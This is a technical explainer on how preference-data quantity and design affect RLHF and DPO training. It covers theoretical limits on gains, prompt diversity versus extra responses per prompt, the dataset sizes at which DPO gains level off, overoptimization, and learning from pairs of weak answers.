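Because the exponential function curves upward, $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ can't exceed $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$ (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the expression from the first half with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The derivation doesn't depend on how the developer uses the comparisons, so the limit applies with or without a separate reward model.

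The team also showed that a method can come fairly close to the limit. It compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once (774 responses when $M$ = 300,000), which reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of at most $e^K$ suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, the best of 774 responses is about 3.2σ above average, while the limit is 5.2σ. The ratio of the limit to the method's result shrinks towards 1.41 as $M$ and $K$ grow. With noisy labels, the improvement grows in the same way if the method ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, since random errors average out.

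In this theory, the smaller of $K$ and $\log(1+2pM)$ sets the limit. Optimizing harder cannot raise the limit once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, and more comparisons cannot raise it while $K$ is smaller. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing $K$ in step with $\log(pM)$. When $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, the formula predicts a plateau rather than the decline that real reward models often cause.

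### 500 times the data for 40% more gain

If $K$ is large and $p$ is left out, the gain grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times the data, therefore increases the gain by about 40%. Compared with the gain at 300,000, doubling the data to 600,000 adds 2.7%, and adding 10% would take about 4.2 million comparisons. One more comparison adds about 700 times as much gain at 600 comparisons as it does at 300,000.

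A small $p$ changes these figures considerably. The table gives the limit from the full formula, with $K$ large enough not to matter.

| $p$ | Limit at 600 comparisons | Limit at 300,000 comparisons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77σ | 5.16σ | 37% |
| 0.01 | 2.26σ | 4.17σ | 84% |
| 0.001 | 1.26σ | 3.58σ | 185% |

When comparisons carry over poorly between prompts, the limit is lower but rises faster with more data. A team working on widely varied requests might therefore gain more from a large dataset than the 40% figure suggests. No one has measured $p$ for a real dataset, and in the theory it is only a rough summary of how well preferences generalize.

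### Testing the law

To test the predicted growth, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family as the gold judge. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and had the judge label 300 separate pairs per prompt. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

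The formula $a + b\,f(M)$ was fitted to peak gold reward at ten dataset sizes, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using four choices of $f$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, $\log M$ for 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ for 80.3% and $M$ for 57.1%. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 98.9% and 97.2%, respectively.

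The same pattern appeared when the test was repeated with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the judge's true preference, though the fit was slightly looser. It also appeared when best-of-N was replaced with a calculation that reweights the 8,192 responses as ideal KL-penalized training would.

These results clearly rule out steady growth with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ much less clearly. For the smallest proxy the two fit equally well within error, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better when labels were noiseless. The choice makes only a moderate difference for planning. If both curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, another 500-fold increase would add as much as the first under $\log M$ and 77% as much under $\sqrt{\log M}$.

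The free constant $a$ also weakens the test, because it lets the fitted curve start at any height. A good fit therefore supports the shape of the growth but not the prediction of 40%.

The experiment also varied the number of prompts and the length of training along with the number of comparisons. The team increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Each update of the reward model used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Greater variety of prompts or longer training could explain part of the rise. Repeated passes over the smaller datasets, as in the check by Gao and colleagues, would help to separate these causes.

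These tests involved no policy training, and no humans labeled pairs or judged answers. The best N was also chosen afterwards, using the gold judge's scores on the test prompts. A developer without such a judge would have to guess the best N and would usually gain less.

### The best-of-N limit should have mattered sooner

The experiment does not fit the theory in one important respect. At N = 8,192, $K$ is about 8.0 nats, while $\log M$ reaches 12.6 at 300,000 comparisons. If $p$ were 1, $K$ would be the smaller term for every dataset above about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would not raise the theoretical limit above 4.0σ. But the measured gains kept following the curve up to 300,000 comparisons.

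A small $p$ could explain this. If $p$ is below about 0.005, the data term stays under 8 for every dataset in the test. Such a small $p$ is plausible, since an answer to one prompt rarely suits another. But the limit would then at least double over the range instead of rising by 40%, and because $a$ and $b$ are free to vary, both cases fit almost equally well.

The gains may also have been well below the limit, in which case more data could raise them just by improving a poor proxy. The curve would then describe how quickly a small reward model learns rather than how much information the comparisons contain. Even a perfect reward model choosing the best of 8,192 responses would gain only about 3.8σ if rewards were normally distributed. In the four prompts the team examined, rewards had a longer tail on the low side, which would usually make exceptionally good answers rarer.

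A more serious mismatch is that the theory treats every response's reward as independent, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. In the experiment, each training response appeared in only one pair, and every response in the final test was new. Taken literally, the theory would allow no gain on new responses and at most 0.56σ on the compared ones, which is the average advantage of the better of two random draws. The real reward models succeeded because they learned features that many good answers share. The theory can account for this if a "response" means a recurring kind of answer instead of a particular text, but then it is more an analogy than an explanation. The observed results therefore support the slow growth with $M$ better than the proof does.

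### When the developer chooses which pairs to label

The limit also assumes that the developer fixes the pairs in advance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind dropped that assumption. Their method updates the reward model and the policy as labels arrive, and uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to help choose which responses to compare. With Gemma models and fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline RLHF with 200,000. They expect their method with one million labels to match offline RLHF with one billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

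Such ratios are less impressive when the gain grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with the number of comparisons $M$. Under that law, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the gain by 11%, and going from one million to one billion raises it by 22%. A method that raises the gain by 10% can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by about 90%.

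## Is it better to collect new prompts or more responses to the same prompts?

A dataset of 60,000 preference comparisons can contain 60,000 prompts with one pair of responses each, or 10,000 prompts with four responses each, since four responses form six pairs. Meta collected two responses per prompt for Llama 2 to cover more prompts, while OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine per prompt for InstructGPT. In most experiments that compare the two approaches, new prompts helped more. In the main exception, which compared two responses per prompt with four, the extra responses helped more.

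### Reward models trained on 11,000 mathematics questions

Hou and colleagues compared the two approaches for reward models in mathematics. In one series of runs, they used all 11,000 questions in a training set and sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and raised the number of questions from one eighth of the set to all of it. The two series overlap in total number of solutions. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both give 55,000.

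Each reward model then chose the best of 4 or 64 answers that GLM4-9B-chat wrote to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Among datasets of equal size, those with more questions consistently gave higher accuracy, and the difference was larger with 64 answers, where the reward model's errors matter more. Extra solutions to the same questions also helped, but less. With 40 solutions per question, accuracy rose almost linearly as the number of questions increased.

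The team measured diversity as the number of different questions. All of them were mathematics questions, so the advantage did not come from covering new subjects. However, datasets of the same size can take different amounts of work to build, because each new question needs a reliable answer, while a program can mark another solution to a question with a known answer with almost no extra work. A developer with few questions may therefore still benefit from sampling many solutions to each.

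A standard formula from survey sampling shows why repeated prompts are worth less. Suppose that a dataset has $n$ prompts with $m$ labeled examples each, and that examples sharing a prompt have correlation $\rho$. For estimating an average, the dataset is worth as much as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. With an invented correlation of 0.1, 11,000 prompts with 5 examples each are worth about 39,000 independent examples, but 1,375 prompts with 40 each are worth only about 11,000. No prompt can ever count for more than $1/\rho$ examples, which is 10 in this case.

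If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as one more labeled example, the formula implies that the best number of examples per prompt is $\sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, this is 3 if the two cost the same and about 9 if a prompt costs ten times as much. These figures are only a rough guide, because training a reward model is more complicated than estimating an average.

This correlation caused overfitting when OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model. OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update stopped the overfitting and made the model much more accurate on held-out comparisons.

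### DPO on repeated prompts

The Allen Institute for AI tested both approaches with DPO while developing Tülu 3, a family of open models released in November 2024. Scores rose noticeably on several benchmarks when it increased the number of unique prompts, its measure of diversity.

They then enlarged UltraFeedback without adding prompts. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and the usual version takes one pair from each prompt. They formed more pairs from the same responses, which expanded it to 180,000 pairs and then to 383,000, nearly all of the six possible pairs per prompt. Average performance at 383,000 pairs was about the same as at 64,000. Scores fell slightly on GSM8K, the reading test DROP and AlpacaEval.

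Longer training could explain the gains from unique prompts, but the second experiment makes this less likely, because adding pairs there brought no gain.

Re-pairing adds little information because GPT-4 had already rated all four responses, and those ratings determine the winner of every pair. The new pairs expose the policy to more of the responses, but they also change which ones it learns to favor. If a dataset has one pair per prompt and the best response always wins, the policy learns to favor only the best responses. Among all six pairs, the best response wins three, the second-best wins two and the third-best wins one, so half of the pairs favor a response that is not the best available. This may explain the slight declines.

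*MPPO* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the same four responses differently. Its loss compares the best response with the other three together, so the weaker ones never count as winners. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, MPPO had a win rate of 21.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 15.9% for DPO. But MPPO also drops DPO's reference model and averages over response length. SimPO, which makes the same two changes, reached 23.4% with a single pair per prompt. MPPO's advantage over DPO may therefore have little to do with the extra responses.

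New responses to old prompts may help more than new pairings of old responses. The Tülu 3 developers took prompts from UltraFeedback and two other datasets, generated new responses with more recent models and had GPT-4o rate them. DPO worked better on the new versions than on the originals. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), DPO on randomly chosen pairs of new responses raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.6 points, compared with 3.6 for UltraFeedback's original pairs. Both experiments replaced the old responses rather than adding to them, and the new ones may simply have been better.

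In work published in March 2025, Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the Ling models, repeated prompts in its DPO data and sampled additional responses to them at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Performance fell slightly, and the developers concluded that diverse and unique prompts matter more. The new responses may have added little variety, because samples from one model often resemble one another even at different temperatures.

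A much smaller experiment gave a similar result. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used DPO to train a model to continue sonnets. It measured quality with chrF, which counts the character sequences a text shares with a reference text. With 65 pairs on 65 prompts the model had not seen in SFT, the score rose by 0.28 points. With 325 pairs on 65 prompts, five per prompt, the score never exceeded the SFT model's. These differences are too small to be strong evidence by themselves.

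### Prompts that the model has already seen in SFT

Developers often reuse SFT prompts for DPO, so a prompt that is new to the preference dataset may already have been used to train the model. The Tülu 3 developers compared 100,000 prompts from their SFT data with prompts from the same sources that they had left out of SFT. The unseen prompts gave slightly better results.

The advantage did not hold for every source. For WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, adding only the prompts already used in SFT gave a better average than adding both used and unused ones. The final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model left out the unused WildChat prompts, while the one for the 70-billion-parameter model included about 83,000 of them. Both datasets also reused many other SFT prompts. The number of different prompts in the dataset therefore seems to matter more than whether the model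 has seen them before.

### When four responses beat two

The strongest evidence for collecting more responses comes from Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They fixed the total number of ranked responses and compared two, three and four responses per prompt, so more responses per prompt meant fewer prompts. They trained models with preference ranking optimization (PRO), which uses the whole ranking, and with ordinary SFT on only the top-ranked response. The table shows average reward-model scores when the total was 48,000 responses.

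| Method and model | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, OPT 1.3B | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| SFT, OPT 1.3B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| PRO, LLaMA 7B | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| SFT, LLaMA 7B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Four responses also beat two in all four rows when the total was only 6,000 responses. Every run lasted 4,000 steps, so longer training cannot explain the difference. Starting from 12,000 prompts with two responses each, doubling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's PRO score by 1.0 point, while doubling the responses per prompt raised it by 2.5. Starting from 1,500 prompts, the gains were 2.5 points from more prompts and 4.6 from more responses.

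Song and colleagues suggest that a few prompts are enough to bring out abilities the model already has, and that longer rankings give clearer signals. But SFT, which trains only on the top response, gained about as much as PRO, so much of the benefit probably comes from having a better response to imitate. If quality is normally distributed, the best of two random responses is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above it.

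The design favored extra responses in other ways too. The original dataset, HH-RLHF, has two responses per prompt, and the team added one each from two other models, Curie and Alpaca. The four responses probably differed more than repeated samples from one model would. A reward model then ranked them, and another from the same open-source project scored the trained policies. If the two reward models score responses similarly, picking the top response from a longer list would raise the final score even without a real improvement. However, direct comparisons of the LLaMA models' answers by GPT-4 supported the same conclusion.

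The comparison also depends on how annotations are counted. The team counted each response as one annotation, so a ranking of four responses counted as twice as many annotations as a ranking of two, although it contains six pairs instead of one. At 48,000 responses, the dataset with two per prompt contains 24,000 pairs and the one with four contains 72,000. Comparing them at equal numbers of pairs, as in the Tülu 3 experiment, would give the first dataset three times as many prompts as it has here.

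### A measure of prompt diversity

Song and colleagues thought that the number of prompts was too crude a measure of diversity, because large datasets contain many near-duplicates. They proposed

$$d = r_{\mathrm{unique}} \times m^{p}$$

where $m$ is now the number of prompts and $r_{\mathrm{unique}}$ is the number of distinct two-token sequences divided by the total number of such sequences. A token is a word or part of a word. The team set the exponent $p$ to 0.5, so doubling the number of prompts raises diversity by at most 41%, and by less if the new prompts repeat familiar wording.

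Across datasets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, reward scores rose almost linearly with $d$, and this fit was much better than a linear fit to the number of prompts. That comparison is a weak test of $d$, because returns to more prompts were clearly diminishing and many other curves that flatten out would also fit better than a straight line.

The team then started with 6,000 prompts and added 6,000 more, preferring those that shared the fewest two-token sequences with existing prompts. Diversity was 19.8, compared with 18.9 for random additions. Scores rose by about 0.25 points on average across six comparisons, but fell in one. Varied wording may be a poor stand-in for varied tasks, or a 5% increase in diversity may be too small to matter.

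### From 2 to 400 samples per prompt

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied only the number of responses they sampled per prompt before choosing a pair, keeping the prompts and the number of pairs fixed. They scored responses to UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model, then trained with DPO on one pair per prompt. The usual method makes the highest-scoring response the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.

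With that method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained most from the first few extra samples. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 23.8% before DPO, 31.9% with two samples per prompt and 45.2% with five. It rose only to 46.9% with 20 samples, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Going from two samples to five added 9.0 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 0.9 for a Mistral model that had just gone through SFT.

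The decline came from how the losing response was chosen. The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples, where the winner is always the highest-scoring response.

| Position of the losing response | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3 |
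| Two standard deviations above | 28.4 |

Rejected responses scoring anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. Pairs with very similar scores worked badly, probably because the reward model often can't reliably identify the better response. At the other extreme, the worst of 400 responses is likely to be an outlier, such as garbled text, that a good policy would rarely generate.

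Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They argue that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples, until the pair is so easy to tell apart that the DPO loss provides almost no training signal. But DPO uses only which response won, not the scores, so a large gap weakens the signal only if the policy can also easily tell the responses apart. The training loss suggests that it could, since the loss was lowest for pairs of the best and worst responses.

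Their remedy is to choose the winner from all the samples but the loser from only five. With this change, performance rose for all four models as samples increased from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly after 100. But the gains were modest for the amount of sampling. At 400 samples, the team's best-against-two-below pairs gave 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with the 48.2% and 35.2% an earlier study had reported for DPO on the same model with five samples.

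### The first few responses are worth the most

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they varied the number of responses over different ranges and counted different things.

| Study | What it counted | Source of the extra responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Labeled solutions | More samples, from 5 to 40 per question | New questions helped more |
| Tülu 3 | Pairs | The same four responses, paired again | Only new prompts helped |
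| Ling | Training pairs | New samples at different temperatures | Repeated prompts hurt slightly |
| Song and colleagues | Responses | Two other models, from 2 to 4 per prompt | More responses helped more |
| Xiao and colleagues | Samples per prompt, with one pair each | More samples, from 2 to 400 per prompt | Large early gains, then small gains or a decline |

Going from two responses per prompt to four or five makes it much more likely that the winner is a good answer. Beyond that, each extra response helps less, and it becomes better to collect new prompts. This would explain why Song's team, which stopped at four responses, favored adding responses, while Hou's team, which started at five, favored adding prompts. It also fits the Tülu 3 result, because the usual UltraFeedback pairs already use the ratings of all four responses to pick a winner, so further pairs could not improve that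 choice.

This explanation is untested, since no experiment here covers the whole range with one training method and one judge. It also applies better to policies than to reward models. A policy learns to write like the winning response, so improving that response helps it directly, but a reward model has to rank both good and bad answers, so it may benefit from a wider variety of responses.

The number of unique prompts can also be misleading, because a prompt that always gets nearly identical answers adds to the count but gives the policy little to learn from. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranked UltraFeedback prompts by how much the predicted preferences between their responses varied. DPO on human-labeled pairs from the top 10% gave a better model than even the best checkpoint from a run on the full set, reached after 64% of the data.

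### Sampling many responses but labeling few pairs

Sampling a response costs developers far less than paying a person to judge one, so they don't have to label every response. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating many responses to each prompt and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs. Twenty responses to a prompt give 190 possible pairs. Their method chooses pairs across all prompts at once, before any are labeled.

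One method for choosing which pairs of responses to label estimates how much each pair would help pin down the policy's parameters. It combines the estimates for a selection of pairs into a single matrix. Researchers proved upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best possible one, and the choice of pairs affects both bounds only through this matrix, so a developer can compare selections before paying for labels. A pair adds little if it would reveal the same thing as pairs already selected, which is the weakness of re-pairing the same four responses.

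The proofs assume a simplified policy that can represent people's true preferences exactly. In DPO experiments on film reviews and HH-RLHF, the method outperformed common ways of choosing pairs when both used the same number of labels. A developer could therefore sample 20 responses to a prompt, pay for one or two comparisons, and spend the rest of the labeling budget on other prompts.

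## At what dataset size do gains from DPO level off?

The dataset size at which gains level off depends on the benchmark, the preference pairs and how far training moves the policy. For Olmo 3, a later family of open models than Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI trained with DPO on increasing numbers of pairs (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024 were still rising when the other two began to fall.

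The team therefore tried several values for both the number of pairs and the learning rate, and kept the combination that did best on its development benchmarks. Its published mixes contain 200,000 prompts for the reasoning model and about 260,000 for the chat model, well past the peak for AlpacaEval. Tülu 3 had used 271,000 prompts for its 8-billion-parameter model, according to Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Mixes of this size make sense if scores on some of the tasks they cover are still improving at that point. But a good result with 271,000 pairs does not rule out a better one with 150,000.

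### More pairs usually mean more updates

Developers usually go through DPO data only once, so a larger dataset also means more updates. At 128 pairs per update, 100,000 pairs give 781 updates and 271,000 give 2,117. The AlpacaEval score in the Olmo 3 experiment could have fallen because the later pairs added no useful information or because the policy had trained for too long. Ettinger and colleagues favor the second explanation, describing dataset size and learning rate as two ways to control the total amount of optimization.

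A clean test would compare, for example, 50,000 pairs seen four times with 200,000 pairs seen once. Gao and colleagues ran a test like this for reward models, but the evidence for policies is more piecemeal. Song and colleagues found that new prompts helped at a fixed number of steps, but they used PRO and SFT rather than DPO. For Tülu 3, re-pairing old responses lengthened DPO training without an average gain. Repeated passes may help slightly when there is very little data. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, the run on 65 sonnet pairs did best at epoch 4.

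In the range where the Olmo 3 curves turn down, none of these experiments varies the number of new prompts while holding the number of DPO updates fixed.

### How DPO overoptimizes without a reward model

Another way to separate the effects of data and optimization is to keep the pairs and the number of updates fixed and vary the strength of the KL penalty, β. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses (DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at the end of one pass and at four earlier points.

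Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With a weak penalty on that movement, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest. The useful amount of data therefore depends on the training settings as well as the dataset. A developer who sees gains stop early can try a stronger penalty or a lower learning rate before concluding that the remaining pairs are useless.

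Gao and colleagues fitted their PPO results with the curve $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. A curve of the same form also fitted these results, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as $d$ increases than they are for this exact formula.

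DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, which makes the decline puzzling at first. The explanation that Rafailov and colleagues give is that the loss leaves too much undetermined. It depends only on the gap between the scores of the two responses in each pair:

$$u = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Suppose the reference model gives each of two short answers a probability of 10%, and training lowers the winner to 5% and the loser to 1%. The winner is now five times as likely as the loser, so $u$ has grown and the loss has fallen. But 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, which no pair covers and which may be much worse than either of these two.

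In these experiments, win rates first improved as the probability of the winning response fell, and declined only later. A falling probability is therefore not a warning sign in itself, which makes it hard to know when to stop training.

The DPO loss also has no natural stopping point, because a larger gap always lowers it. The three losses treat the gap differently:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect of a very large gap |
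|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | Loss keeps falling towards zero |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-u)$ | No further change once $u$ reaches 1 |
| IPO | $(u-1)^2$ | Loss rises again |

IPO penalizes gaps above 1, and its policies generally stayed closer to the reference model and overoptimized less. The largest IPO model showed little or no decline. SLiC also removes the incentive for larger gaps but behaved much like DPO, so removing that incentive was not enough by itself to reduce overoptimization.

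Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly predicted the win rate, so developers have to test checkpoints or dataset sizes on real tasks to find the best stopping point, as the Olmo 3 team did. Correcting the loss for response length did not prevent the decline, although length was clearly one of the features that the policies exaggerated, especially the smallest policy.

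The more recent Olmo 3 curves show a similar rise and fall on general benchmarks. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies another feature that DPO can exploit. Policies can learn to recognize which model wrote each response, which lowers the loss without making their answers better.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

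If extra pairs can do harm, developers need to know which ones to add. In most preference datasets, strong models write the winning responses. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than the quality of either one.

In their simplest experiment, "quality" meant the number of section headings in bold type. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer on average. The team trained it on answers with two or three headings, both below its usual number:

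| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to another answer with 3 | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's responses more like its training examples, while DPO exaggerated the differences between chosen and rejected responses far beyond what the examples showed. DPO can take this too far, and here the model had begun to turn nearly every word into a heading.

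The effect was much smaller for real quality. The team removed UltraFeedback responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the winning responses lowered the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. In another test, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model, which raised its average to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

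They then applied the idea to the full Tülu 3 recipe. For each prompt, the winner came from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and the loser from one with 1.5 billion. No judge checked which response was better. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on average across 11 benchmarks, even though Tülu 3 had used responses from models with around 70 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings. The method worked only if the winning responses were not much worse than the starting model's own. Above that level, the difference in quality between winner and loser mattered most.

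### A 32-billion-parameter model against one with 0.6 billion

The Olmo 3 team adopted this method because further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made its reasoning model worse. The same kind of answers were still useful for DPO when paired with answers from Qwen3 0.6B.

For the chat model, Ettinger and colleagues compared several ways to build pairs, starting from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model.

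| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer response models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response as the loser | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pair combined | 60.4 | 49.8 |

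Preference data made with better response models and a better judge brought no average gain over the older data. The team suspects that nearly all the responses were good, so the preferred and rejected ones differed too little. Deliberately making the rejected responses worse added two points.

The AlpacaEval scores complicate this explanation. The newer responses raised them by 12.3 points while the average stayed flat, so they improved chat quality at the expense of other skills. Combining the two kinds of pair gave a 2.8-point improvement over the Qwen3 pairs alone, but about two thirds of it came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

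Large differences between the two answers in a pair can also teach a model to write longer answers rather than better ones. Bigger models write longer answers, and in a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The team limited the length difference to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn data. This lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal tests. The resulting model also improved more steadily during later reinforcement learning and ended up better.

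### The limits of using only two models

Length is one of many ways in which two models differ. Curci and colleagues showed how such habits let a policy guess the winner without judging quality. Suppose that the model that always writes the winner uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the model that writes the loser uses it in a share $p_r$. One simple rule picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses if both or neither have them. If the winner uses them more often, the rule is right with probability

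$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the winning model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the losing model in 20%, bullet points alone identify 80% of winners. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower that percentage, so a larger dataset only reinforces the shortcut. With many models, each of which sometimes wins and sometimes loses, most of these stylistic differences cancel out. Habits that better models share, such as writing longer responses, would remain.

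To test this, the team kept the prompts from the OLMo 2 preference data and replaced the responses. Every run had 1,000 updates of 128 pairs, so differences in training length could not explain the results. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks. The original data used many models and a language-model judge. The single-pair column averages five datasets, each written by one large and one small model. The last column uses nine models, ranked roughly by their benchmark scores, without a judge.

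| Trained model | Original data | Single pair of models | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Using more models helped three of the four, though none matched the original data. Policies trained on data from a single pair of models also ranked about 27 percentage points more of their training pairs correctly than those trained on the original data, but their benchmark results did not improve correspondingly. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting separated winners from losers with a score of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance. The team did not retrain with the formatting differences removed, so the evidence that these differences caused the weak results is indirect.

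These results conflict with the success of single pairs in the Tülu 3 recipe and in Olmo 3. Poorly matched prompts probably don't explain the conflict, because single pairs also failed on the model for which the prompts were chosen. That model, with 1 billion parameters, gained 4.8 points from the original data and lost 0.1 on average with single pairs. It may have been too small to learn the subtler differences in quality, since the two successful recipes trained models with 7 billion parameters or more. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because single pairs also did poorly with Curci and colleagues' 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Single pairs may be less reliable, and the Olmo 3 result supports using them alongside judged pairs from many models.

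### Does the winning answer matter more?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the quality of the winning response matters most. The experiments started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model and used five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by a reward model. With the worst response always as the loser, changing the winner from the second-worst response to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Keeping the best response as the winner and changing the loser from the worst to the second-best lowered the score only to 33.6.

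Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so the team tested the two effects separately. Better preferred responses raised the score from 24.3 to 33.0 when the gap stayed nearly constant. Cutting the gap almost in half while keeping the same preferred responses lowered the score only from 33.0 to 31.6.

Their theory helps to explain how both teams could be right. If winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

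$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and losers written by the reference model, the policy copies the winners, so their quality limits its own. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a response twice as common among winners as among losers gains a factor of 1,024 over one equally common in both. The policy can therefore go well beyond its examples, as it did with the bold headings, but small accidental differences between winners and losers are amplified in the same way. Real training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

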